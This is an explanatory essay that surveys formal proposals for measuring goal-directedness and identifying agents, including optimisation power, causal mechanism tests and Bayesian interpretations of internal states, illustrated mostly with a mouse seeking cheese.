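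The cycle can be avoided by giving each time step its own variable, because two mice that move at the same moment can respond only to each other's earlier moves. To score one mouse, the observer can treat the other as part of the environment. A successful bluff then counts in the first mouse's favour, because it raises the expected utility of the whole run. But this works only while the second mouse's policy stays fixed. If the second mouse learns from the first mouse's habits, it would behave differently against any alternative policy, and the expected utilities used to compute the score would be wrong. The objection therefore still applies to systems that adapt to one another, and the score becomes even harder to compute for them.

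The objection about the *granularity* of goals is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still come if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow? Rajcic and Søgaard ask more generally how an observer can tell which of two goals a system has when one consists of the other's conditions plus one more.

MEG can sometimes distinguish a broad goal from a narrow one. If the first two of the four rooms contain cheese, a mouse that visits those two equally often scores 0.69 for cheese but only 0.14 for being in the first room, so the broader goal predicts its behavior better. A mouse that always enters the first room scores 1.39 for the room and 0.69 for cheese. Yet that mouse may want any cheese and have no reason to walk further. MEG has no penalty for narrow goals, so it counts a harmless habit as part of what the mouse wants,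 as it did with the nearest squares in CliffWorld.

If all the cheese in the maze is cheddar, the goals "cheese" and "cheddar" have the same expected utility under every policy, so they must have the same MEG score. An observer could add brie to test whether the mouse prefers cheddar, but this would leave its other possible preferences untested. To distinguish any other pair of goals, the observer needs a variable that records the difference and an environment in which the two goals favour different choices. MEG can therefore measure how well a stated goal predicts behaviour in a given environment, but a high score does not establish that the system has that goal.

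## Measures based on how rarely chance does as well

MEG measures how well a goal predicts a system's choices. Another group of definitions is based on success, so that a system is goal-directed if few random alternatives would have done as well. These definitions differ in whether outcomes, policies or goals are drawn at random. Most of them also favour goals that are simple to state, because any behaviour is a rare success at some sufficiently contrived goal.

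### Optimisation power

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) starts from a ranking of all possible outcomes by preference. The *optimisation power* behind an outcome x is

OP(x) = −log₂(number of outcomes at least as good as x / number of all outcomes).

The result is in bits. An outcome in the top half of the ranking scores at least 1 bit, and one in the top 1/1,024 scores at least 10 bits. If some outcomes are more likely than others when nothing is optimising, the measure uses their probabilities instead of counts.

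Suppose a mouse runs through ten mazes, each with cheese in one of two arms, and prefers more cheese to less. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of hits and misses.

| Pieces of cheese found | Sequences at least as good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 bits |
| 9 | 11 | 6.5 bits |
| 8 | 56 | 4.2 bits |
| 5 | 638 | 0.7 bits |
| 0 | 1,024 | 0 bits |

A mouse that misses every piece of cheese scores 0 for wanting cheese and 10 bits for wanting to avoid it. MEG, by contrast, gives this mouse the same score for wanting cheese as a mouse that gets every piece.

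The score describes one outcome, so luck can raise it. A mouse that turns at random will find eight or more pieces in about 5% of runs. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* compares the score to a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme. Neither number depends on how an optimiser would have performed. If every optimiser achieves at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 times.

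The formula also needs a preference ranking, which the observer may not know. Thirty coin flips produce some sequence of heads and tails, and a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would have achieved 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that attributing a goal must shorten the whole description of what happens. Specifying a random-looking sequence of 30 flips takes about 30 bits, so the supposed goal saves nothing. There must also be no better description that avoids goals. If a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" describes its behavior without attributing a goal to it.

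A rarer outcome can be easier to achieve. Another commenter imagines two tasks that each require ten million bits of output. In the first, all the bits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the bits must form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success scores less, even though the task is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for someone who could only try strings at random, and that it looks easy to us because we immediately think of a short program that solves it.

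### The bottle cap and the liver

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan (2018) argues against the broader idea that a system optimises a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle cap would count as optimising the amount of water in a bottle, because the water would evaporate or spill without it. Filan thinks the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep the water in.

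He concedes that Yudkowsky can exclude the cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" describes it more simply than a goal does. But he dislikes this solution because it would also exclude a program that optimises badly, in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its source code. Such a program would also have a better description than its goal, but he thinks it should still count as an optimiser.

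His second example is his own liver, which has no such simple description. If it were missing or behaved very differently, he would die and earn nothing. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make him richer. It therefore does far better than chance at maximising his bank balance, but it would be absurd to call that its goal, since the liver processes chemicals and affects his money only indirectly.

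Filan concludes that a definition should refer to the system's internal workings. He calls gradient ascent an optimisation algorithm because he can see that each step improves the objective a little. He also wants people who train a neural network to be able to find out, before running it, whether it optimises for something unintended.

In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that the same test can also miss real optimisers. He borrows from thought experiments in which a person is responsible for an act even though they could not have avoided it. In a version for the maze, an experimenter would carry the mouse to the cheese whenever it made a wrong turn. The mouse follows the smell and never needs help, but every other policy would also get it to the cheese, so a comparison with chance detects no optimisation.

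### Convergence despite disturbance

Alex Flint (2020) tries to avoid these cases in *The ground of optimization* by looking at how a whole physical system changes over time. He defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even when something disturbs it. His definition depends on what would have happened from other starting points and after other disturbances, while Yudkowsky's measure needs only the final outcome.

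One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds √2 by repeatedly adjusting an estimate x to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate halfway through, the following steps still bring it to √2. With the step size in his code, the program reaches √2 from starting values between 0 and about 15.9, but from −1 it settles on −√2, and from 30 the estimates grow without limit. The basin is therefore smaller than the one Flint gives, which is every number that the computer can represent.

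Billiard balls fail Flint's test because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite also fails, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. A tree passes because it grows toward full size from a seed or a sapling, and may grow back even if someone cuts it off at the base.

The bottle cap fails the definition for two reasons. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin. If a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back. Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is the part that optimises, comparing it to asking whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting". The optimising system is a person trying to make money, together with the surrounding economy, and the liver is one of many parts it needs.

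This approach handles the liver example by not trying to find the optimiser's boundary. Flint does not claim that every optimising system is an agent, and a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley counts as an optimising system. *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring" optimisation. Flint distinguishes them from agents by degree. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over a barrier, so the ball and robot together withstand more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone. The robot is also *retargetable*, because a tiny change to its memory can make it pursue a different destination just as reliably, while no comparably small change would redirect a rolling ball. Flint suggests that retargetability may be close to what people mean by agency.

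The definition also doesn't specify how small the target must be. Flint says the universe, as it drifts toward disorder, is at best an extremely weak optimising system, since nearly all its possible configurations are already disordered. One could measure the strength of an optimising system as minus the logarithm of the target's share of the basin. This is Yudkowsky's formula with the basin as the set of outcomes, and it requires the same decision about how to count configurations.

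### Success against random policies

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy calls for a theory that identifies agents and their goals without assuming a particular utility function. Such a theory could help an AI learn people's values by treating them as agents, and help researchers study agents that arise unintentionally, for example through evolution. An earlier measure by Legg and Hutter scores a policy's intelligence but takes its rewards as given. Kosoy also objects that changing the programming language used to measure simplicity can change the scores, with no useful limit on how much.

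Her own measure compares policies, not outcomes. Let ξ be a simplicity prior over policies, so that a policy with a short program is more likely to be drawn. For a policy π and utility function U, the score is

g(π, U) = −log₂ Pr_{π′∼ξ}(E[U | π′] ≥ E[U | π]) − K(U),

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. The first term is large if a random policy rarely does as well as π, and the second penalises complicated goals. The observer looks for the utility function with the highest score. PreDCA, Kosoy's proposal for an AI that infers its user's values from behaviour, uses the same two ingredients. It gives U a weight proportional to 2^−K(U) divided by the probability in the formula, and the logarithm of that ratio is g.

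The penalty prevents π from getting a high score from the utility function that simply rewards π for its own outputs. Only an exact copy of π does as well on that function. The prior draws such a copy with probability at least 2^−K(π), so the first term is at most K(π). But the function has to contain a description of π, so its own complexity is also about K(π). The two terms cancel and leave a score near zero, apart from a constant that depends on the programming language. The function that never gives any reward produces no higher score, because every policy does as well on it as π and the first term is therefore zero.

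This works only if the prior over policies favours simple ones. Suppose a mouse turns left at 100 forks in a row, and the goal "always turn left" takes 10 bits to state. If all sequences of turns were equally likely, the probability of matching the mouse by chance would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, and the score would be 100 − 10 = 90 bits. With a simplicity prior, the rule "always turn left" also takes about 10 bits, so the first term is at most about 10 and the score is about zero. The same correction applies to the ten million identical bits, which a very short program can print.

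A policy scores well only if its goal is much simpler than any policy that achieves the goal equally well. The interpreter that limited the comparison of agents with devices therefore limits this measure too. If the interpreter, including a model of the environment, is c bits long, it turns U into an optimal policy of K(U) + c bits. No policy does better, so the probability in the formula is at least 2^−(K(U) + c), and g cannot exceed c. A comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raises a related worry that some very agentic programs may score low, because explicit optimisation algorithms are simple.

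Kosoy has considered two ways around this limit. The first judges policies against Solomonoff's mixture of all computable environments. No program can calculate the best policy for that mixture, so the short planner does not exist. The second counts computing time and memory as part of a policy's complexity. As with the speed prior, slow planning then adds to the complexity, so higher scores are possible.

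The liver remains a problem because the measure still classifies it as an agent with some goal. Most random replacements for a liver would kill its owner, so the real one scores well on the goal of increasing the owner's bank balance if its behaviour is much more complicated than that goal. A goal such as keeping the owner healthy may score higher, because it is closer to what the liver does.

### Policies that suit many goals

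Xu and Rivera wanted something easier to calculate. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, they compare three ways of drawing a policy at random:

- *Uniform policy sampling* (UPS) treats all policies as equally likely.
- *Uniform reward sampling* (URS) gives every transition between states a random reward from −1 to 1, then picks a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for those rewards.
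- *Uniform sparsity sampling* (USS) does the same, but gives random rewards to only some transitions and zero to the rest.

A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these methods. The ratio P(π | URS)/P(π | UPS) is high if π is a good policy for unusually many reward functions. The ratio P(π | USS)/P(π | URS) is high if those reward functions tend to be sparse. Sparsity is a proxy for simplicity, since specifying a few rewards takes less information than specifying many. Xu and Rivera also expect sparse rewards to favour far-sighted policies, which can work toward something several steps away.

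In a small example of how the ratios behave, a mouse lives in two rooms, A and B, and at each step either stays or crosses to the other. It values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones. The table gives the probability of drawing each policy, counting only exactly optimal policies and breaking ties at random. In the last column, only one of the four possible transitions has a reward.

| Policy | UPS | URS | USS, one reward |
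|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A and stay there | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Go to B and stay there | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Keep crossing | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.375 |
| Stay in whichever room it starts in | 0.25 | about 0 | 0.125 |

With rewards on every transition, staying in the starting room is almost never optimal, because one room nearly always gives more reward and a mouse that starts in the other should move. Its URS/UPS ratio is therefore close to 0, compared with 1.4 for settling in a particular room, which is a sensible ranking. But the USS/URS ratio is enormous for the mouse that stays where it starts, because it divides 0.125 by almost zero. When rewards are sparse, many policies tie for best, so the difficulty with the zero reward partly returns. For example, if the only reward is a penalty for crossing from A to B, a mouse that never moves is among the best. Drawing the number of rewarded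 transitions at random, as Xu and Rivera do in their first experiment, reduces this effect but does not remove it.

Larger environments have too many reward functions to list, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier. They draw equal numbers of policies by two methods and teach the classifier to recognise which method produced each one. If the classifier gives probability p to the more goal-directed method, then by Bayes's rule that method is p/(1 − p) times as likely as the other to produce the policy. A probability of 0.8, for example, corresponds to a ratio of 4.

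They first tested this on 10,000 randomly generated decision processes with ten states and four actions, in which the system could always stay where it was. They used optimal policies for half of the processes and random policies for the rest. The most useful feature for classification was how often a policy stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could reach. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed stayed in place less often and kept more options open, which earlier work had associated with optimal and power-seeking behaviour. A neural network did no better than logistic regression.

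The second experiment used games from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test environments. Xu and Rivera trained policies on the sampled rewards instead of solving for the best policies, and they report evidence that the ratio can still be measured in these games.

For the third, they fine-tuned Meta's 2023 language model LLaMA-2-7B on school mathematics problems. They trained some versions on every *token*, or piece of text, in each example, and others on a single random token or on ten. A classifier then examined the models' internal activations. When tested on models fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems, it rated the one-token models as most sparsely trained, the ten-token models next and the models trained on every token last.

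These results are early, and Xu and Rivera acknowledge that there is no agreed ground truth for goal-directedness, so the classifiers' labels come from the sampling methods. Good performance therefore shows that the methods leave different traces. The evidence from the language models is especially indirect, because learning from one random token does not give a model a simpler goal than learning from all of them. The classifier may only be detecting how much feedback the model received.

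### What counts as chance

The choice of what to randomise can change the result even when the goal and the behaviour stay the same. Suppose a maze ends in 64 rooms, only one of which contains cheese, and the mouse finds it. If all rooms count equally, the mouse has an optimisation power of 6 bits. But if the corridors funnel half of all random policies into that room, comparison with random policies gives only 1 bit, because the layout makes the cheese easy to reach. *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* makes a similar correction by subtracting a "triviality" term that reflects how easily a random policy reaches the goal. Yudkowsky's formula can also give 1 bit if the observer weights each room by how often random policies lead there.

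In the original maze, with one turn and an accurate smell, each of the four policies is equally likely to be optimal if rewards are independent and random. Xu and Rivera's URS/UPS ratio is therefore 1 for all four, and it can't distinguish a mouse that follows the smell from one that always turns left. The ratio favors policies that serve many goals, so it may give a low score to a system with one unusual goal, such as an animal that only wants to rest wherever it happens to be.

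Optimisation power depends most directly on its prior. If all rooms count equally, adding 64 flooded rooms that no mouse could enter raises the score from 6 bits to 7. Kosoy's measure is more stable, but when the score is small, the choice of programming language can still determine the result, as it can in the comparison of agents with devices. Xu and Rivera's ratio depends on how the observer divides the environment into states and transitions, and on how many of these receive rewards.

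## A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022; published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit qualifies, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The definition excludes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe completely, because the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A comparison with chance gives the rock a high score for stopping the water, since few rocks would do it as well.

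This definition handles several awkward cases well. If Filan's bank began to reward customers for liver failure, his liver would work as before, so it isn't working to increase his bank balance. If an experimenter carries a lost mouse to the cheese, a comparison with chance won't reveal the mouse's goal, because a mouse moving at random would get the cheese too. But if the experimenter goes home and someone moves the cheese, a mouse that wants it will change its route. The test also rules out contrived goals. A utility function that rewards left turns fits a mouse that turns left out of habit, but the mouse would keep turning left if right turns were rewarded instead.

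Each answer comes from an experiment, or from knowing how one would turn out. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does, and so might mistake the rock for an agent. They add that when a system makes only one choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already so short that citing a goal could not shorten it.

### Rules as variables

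Kenton and colleagues treat the mechanisms of a causal model as additional variables. In a *mechanised causal graph*, every ordinary, or *object-level*, variable V has a *mechanism variable* Ṽ, which represents the rule by which V depends on its direct causes. An arrow from X̃ to D̃ means that changing the rule for X changes the rule for D.

Researchers who infer causal graphs from data often assume that the rules governing different variables don't depend on one another. For example, the physical law that relates altitude to temperature is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Kenton and colleagues point out that this assumption fails wherever there are agents, because an agent's policy depends on other rules.

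The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its new position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Unlike the mouse in the maze, this one can't smell the cheese before moving.

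The ordinary arrows are D → X → U. The mechanism variables are the mouse's policy (D̃), the iciness of the floor (X̃) and the distribution of the cheese (Ũ). A mouse that chooses to go right gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), so the best policy depends on both p and q.

| p (moves as chosen) | q (cheese on right) | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left | Best choice |
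|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either |

In the third row, the floor is so slippery that the mouse should aim left to slide right. A mouse that changes its policy this way is an agent. A clockwork mouse that always runs right does as well as the agent in the first row, but its success rate falls to 0.3 in the second and third.

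The mouse needs some way to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it in the squares many times and letting it learn from earlier visits. An intervention on a mechanism applies to every visit, so the mouse can adapt to it. An intervention on an object-level variable affects a single visit after the mouse has finished learning, as when someone lifts it onto the left square once. To measure the policy, the experimenter watches many visits after the mouse has finished learning, and would need infinitely many to measure it exactly.

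### Ends and means

The mouse responds to the ice only because its own position affects whether it gets the cheese. An experimenter can show this with a *structural mechanism intervention*, which gives a variable a rule that does not depend on its direct causes. Suppose a coin toss now decides whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it ends up. A mouse that wants cheese then has no reason to respond to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means of getting cheese.

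Kenton and colleagues call an arrow W̃ → D̃ *terminal* if it passes two tests:

- D̃ still responds to W̃ when the variables that W directly affects no longer depend on W.
- D̃ stops responding to W̃ when the variables that D directly affects no longer depend on D.

The first test shows that W matters for its own sake, and the second shows that the system responds because of what D can bring about. The arrow Ũ → D̃ passes both. It passes the first because U affects nothing further, so the test leaves the situation unchanged. It passes the second because the mouse has no reason to adapt to where the cheese is if its position no longer depends on its choice.

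These tests can distinguish goals that MEG cannot, such as finding cheese and surviving the night. If an experimenter made survival independent of cheese, a mouse that only wanted to survive would stop adapting to where the cheese was, while a mouse that wanted cheese would continue.

### The three algorithms

Algorithm 1 constructs the mechanised graph from experiments. To test for an arrow from W to V, the experimenter fixes every other variable, changes W and checks whether the distribution of V changes. The icy squares example has six variables and so thirty possible arrows. Seven exist: D → X, X → U, an arrow from each of the three mechanisms to its own variable, X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃. The experimenter then applies the two tests to the arrows between mechanisms and marks the terminal ones.

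Algorithm 2 turns the result into a *game graph*, which labels each variable as a decision, a utility or a chance variable. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism and a utility if one leaves it. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The only terminal arrow in the example is Ũ → D̃, so the mouse's choice is a decision, getting the cheese is its utility, and its position is a chance variable.

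Algorithm 3 works in the opposite direction. It starts from a game graph, gives every variable a mechanism and draws an arrow Ṽ → D̃ wherever the rule for V could affect the best choice at D. The criterion extends one by Koller and Milch (2003). It adds an imaginary extra cause of V, and there is an arrow if this cause would help predict the agent's utilities downstream of D even when D and everything the agent observed when choosing are already known. The arrow is terminal if V is one of the agent's own utilities and a causal path runs from D to V without passing through another of them.

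An extra cause of the mouse's position would carry information about the cheese, so the algorithm restores X̃ → D̃. But if the mouse could smell exactly where the cheese was, an extra cause of the cheese's location would give it no new information, so there would be no arrow from the location's mechanism to the mouse's policy. Following the smell is the best policy however often the cheese is on the right. A system that doesn't respond to one change may therefore still be an agent.

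### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem is that Algorithms 1 and 2 together recover the correct game graph, under five assumptions:

- Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, causal paths from its decisions to its utilities tie them into a single group, and no two agents share a utility.
- Agents make the best available choice in every situation, whatever the experimenter has done to the mechanisms.
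- An agent that is indifferent between policies always breaks the tie in the same way.
- Terminal arrows enter only the mechanisms of decisions.
- The experimenter can give any variable any deterministic rule relating it to its direct causes.

In the proof, the experimenter sets the mechanisms so that the agent's utility is 1 if it picks one option and 0 if it picks another. The agent picks the first option, then switches to the second when the experimenter reverses the payoffs. This switch shows that there is a terminal arrow.

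The theorem shows that the algorithms correctly label any ideal agents in a system. It does not show that only agents adapt, because the fourth assumption already excludes anything else that would pass the tests. Without the assumptions, the algorithms still find a decision if the graph includes something the agent wants, or a step toward it, and the experimenter can change that variable in ways the agent cares about and can respond to. But they may also label other variables as decisions.

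Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive. If a robot helps a person and both have the same utility, Algorithm 2 treats them as one agent. In another example, each of two agents affects the other's utility, but the first has no direct effect on its own, so the algorithm misses the first agent. Yet that agent could influence its own utility by adopting a policy that the second would respond to, such as a threat or a promise. The second and third assumptions rule out this kind of strategy.

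The other two theorems concern translation between game graphs and mechanised graphs. If a game graph satisfies the five assumptions, applying Algorithm 3 and then Algorithm 2 returns the original graph. Applying the algorithms in the opposite order to a mechanised graph also returns the original, but this further requires that any mechanism that responds to another also has a terminal arrow entering it. In effect, this means that only decisions respond.

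A proposal for content recommenders illustrates why the condition matters. Everitt and others had suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. They argued from a game graph that the recommender would then have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But developers commonly fit such models to past data about users. If users reacted differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. The mechanised graph shows this influence, while the game graph is the same however the developers built the model.

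### Correcting a diagram of a learning system

The algorithms also correct a diagram of an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic produces Q, a list of estimates of the reward for each action, and the actor uses these estimates to choose an action. The action (A) affects the state (S), which determines the reward (R). The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, Y = Q(A). The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the estimate matches the reward.

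This system as a whole is built to obtain reward, but a standard analysis of its incentives can imply that it isn't trying to affect the reward or the state. In a plausible diagram of it, the critic is the only agent. The analysis looks for variables on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility, and neither the state nor the reward is on one. Paul Christiano raised this case in 2019 as a reason to doubt the analysis.

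Suppose the actor has two actions and an experimenter swaps their effects. As long as the critic's rule stays fixed, the actor keeps choosing the same action, because its utility depends only on the critic's estimates. If the critic's rule can change, its estimates change and the actor's choices follow. So there is an arrow from S̃ to Q̃ but none from S̃ to Ã. The mechanism of A has a terminal arrow from Y, and the mechanism of Q has one from W, so Algorithm 2 identifies two agents with different utilities.

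This explains why the single-agent analysis failed, but it doesn't provide a replacement. Kenton and colleagues say we would need a new concept of incentive to capture how the actor and critic jointly affect the state and reward. They also draw a simpler graph, with fewer variables and one agent, for which the standard analysis gives the expected answer. In a comment on *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov prefers a single agent even in the detailed graph, treating the critic's estimates as part of the actor's rule for choosing.

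### Systems and their makers

A thermostat keeps the same rule even when it controls a cooler, as in Levine's example, so it is not an agent by this definition. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, reinforcement learning would produce a different policy in a different environment, so they count the training process as an agent. The finished policy generally is not an agent, because its rule no longer changes. People are agents because they usually change their behaviour when someone tells them that their actions have new effects.

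Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider a system's origins may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an important insight because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Tom Everitt, a co-author, extended the idea to biology in the comments on zac_kenton's forum summary, *Discovering Agents* (2022). A spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so he sees it as reflecting a decision by evolution. He hoped to define "proper agents", which adapt by themselves instead of inheriting their agency. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably would not.

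Including the maker makes the definition much more permissive. A plumber who picked the rock to block the pipe would have picked a larger one for a wider pipe, and a manufacturer would make a wider cap for a wider bottle. The rock and the bottle cap then belong to larger systems that count as agents. The definition doesn't specify how much of a system's history to include, so two people can agree about the result of every experiment and still disagree about whether something is an agent.

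A language model with fixed weights is harder to classify. It may behave differently if its prompt describes new effects of its actions, but this could be either a new policy or the old policy responding to a new observation. Which it is depends on whether the modeller treats the prompt as part of a mechanism or as an ordinary variable.

### Objections to the definition

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*, objects that the definition doesn't specify what makes a variable a mechanism. A modeller can draw the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithms find an agent only if the model includes them. For example, a mouse might go wherever it smells cheese. If the modeller treats the cheese's location as an ordinary variable, the mouse follows one fixed rule. If the modeller treats the location as a mechanism, the mouse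 switches between the rules "go left" and "go right", and so counts as adapting.

Ryan Carey had raised a similar problem in the comments on zac_kenton's post. To apply the test to a physical system, we would need to know what counts as the system's policy, and which causes of that policy count as representing the effects of its actions. Carey doubted that these questions have objectively right answers. He thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than it showed how to identify them.

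Everitt replied that repeated situations suggest a natural division between ordinary variables, which change from round to round, and mechanisms, which persist. The location of the cheese is therefore an ordinary variable if it changes on every visit. Everitt also pointed to an appendix about an algorithm that repeatedly chooses an arm of a slot machine. Its policy in the second round depends on the arm it chose and the reward it received in the first. If the modeller removes the first round's arm and reward from the graph, a direct arrow remains from the machine's payout rule to the second-round policy. The modeller then merges the rules of the two rounds.

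This answer works well for systems that learn over many similar rounds but doesn't help with one-off decisions. Leventov adds that people can change their policy in response to a single event, and others may anticipate this. For such agents, the boundary between a rule and what happens under it is much less clear.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also objects that the agent's utility has to be among the variables in the graph, whereas MEG adds it as a hypothesis. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if the modeller omits the true utility, the algorithms label its direct causes as utilities instead. If the graph includes cheese but not survival, a mouse that only wants to survive will seem to want cheese for its own sake. Omitting other variables can also change the labels. In a graph containing a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the algorithms label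 the blueprint as the decision and accuracy as the utility. The thermometer is labelled as the decision if the modeller omits the blueprint, and as the utility if the modeller omits accuracy instead.

Another complaint is that the test gives only a yes-or-no result. An arrow exists if changing one rule makes any difference to another, so a mouse that barely adapts counts as an agent just as much as one that adapts perfectly. With real data, an experimenter would have to decide how large a difference to count.

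The experiments would also be hard to carry out. zac_kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs grows that way, but to rule out an arrow between two variables, Algorithm 1 as written must try every combination of values of all the others, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. He suggested merging variables when the running time is too long, and expected the merged model to still show whether a system contains an agent, though not how many. He had no results to support this, and the paper warns that the level of detail may affect whether the algorithms find agents at all.

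Everitt was not very worried about practicality. He thought the work's main value was conceptual, and that an experiment that is possible in principle helps clarify what a claim about agency means. When a commenter pointed out how often the paper refers to "empirical data" and "real systems", he conceded that he had put this slightly too strongly, but said that no algorithm could yet list all the agents in an environment.

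MEG is easier to compute than the causal test and gives a number, but it measures goal-directedness only under the conditions a system normally encounters. The causal test examines how the system responds to new conditions.

### Degrees of adaptation

*Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2023) treats adaptation as a matter of degree. Systems can differ in how fast and how well they adapt, in the range of environmental changes they can handle, and in the range of new goals they can take on. A species that evolves warmer fur over many generations and a person who puts on a coat both adapt to the cold, but the person does so much faster.

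They suggest measuring effectiveness by comparing a system's performance with and without an intervention. On the icy squares, the mouse initially gets the cheese 70% of the time by going right. If the cheese is then moved mostly to the left, a mouse that never adapts succeeds only 30% of the time, while one that adapts at once still succeeds 70% of the time. A mouse that takes 20 visits to adapt gets, on average, 8 fewer pieces of cheese than one that adapts at once. This measure distinguishes all three mice, whereas the original test would classify the two that adapt simply as agents.

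MacDermott and colleagues discuss eight dimensions of agency but leave open whether a single formula could combine them. Four of the dimensions concern adaptation. The other four are the number of options a system has, its influence, how coherently it pursues a goal, and self-preservation. MacDermott and colleagues also announce a result that a system can adapt only if it has a causal model, which would connect this test of behaviour to what the system represents internally.

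## Reading beliefs and goals into a machine's states

Kenton and colleagues test for agency by changing a system's surroundings and watching what it does. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) instead treat a system's internal states as beliefs about the outside world. They accept this interpretation if each new piece of information moves the system to a state whose belief is the one Bayes's rule requires.

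In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) add goals and actions. They count a system as an agent if its workings are consistent with its having beliefs, updating them correctly and acting optimally on them. Unlike Orseau and colleagues, they do not ask whether this description predicts the system better than a mechanical one.

### Beliefs that follow Bayes's rule

A *machine* has a set M of internal states, a set I of inputs and an update rule μ(m′ | m, i), which gives the probability of moving to state m′ after receiving input i in state m. The observer then supplies an interpretation in two parts:

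- The *interpretation map* ψ(h | m) turns each internal state m into a probability distribution over hidden states h of an outside world.
- The *model* κ(h′, i | h) gives the probability that this world moves from h to h′ and produces input i.

Together they give the probability that a machine in state m should assign to each next hidden state and input:

p_m(h′, i) = Σ_h κ(h′, i | h) · ψ(h | m).

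Summing over h′ gives p_m(i), the probability of the input alone. The interpretation is *consistent* if, for every transition that can happen (μ(m′ | m, i) > 0) and every h′,

p_m(h′, i) = p_m(i) · ψ(h′ | m′).

If p_m(i) is positive, we can divide by it. The belief in the new state is then p_m(h′, i)/p_m(i), as Bayes's rule requires.

Suppose a mouse has an internal switch with two states, L and R. A smell of cheese from the left sets the switch to L, and a smell from the right sets it to R. We could interpret L as a belief of 0.8 that the cheese is on the left, and R as a belief of 0.2. We also need a model of where the cheese is and how its location affects the smells. In one possible model, somebody puts the cheese on a random side before each smell, and in another, the cheese never moves. In both, the smell comes from the correct side four times in five.

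| Change of state | Smell | Belief in "left" after the change | Bayes's rule if the cheese moves | Bayes's rule if it stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L to L | left | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| L to R | right | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| R to L | left | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| R to R | right | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

If the cheese moves, the joint probability of "cheese on the left, smell from the left" is ½ × 0.8 = 0.4, and the probability of a smell from the left is 0.5. The new belief must be 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which matches L. All four rows match, so the interpretation is consistent. If the cheese stays put, none of them match, because the switch records only the last smell.

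If the cheese stays in one place, evidence about its location accumulates, and tracking that evidence takes more states. A machine could store n, the number of smells from the left minus the number from the right, and we could interpret n as a belief that the cheese is on the left with probability 4ⁿ/(4ⁿ + 1). This probability is 0.5, 0.8 and 0.94 for n = 0, 1 and 2. Virgo and colleagues describe a similar machine, which infers which of two biased coins is producing its inputs. Another of their machines counts heads and tails separately, and they interpret it as estimating the unknown bias of a single coin.

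### One machine, many beliefs

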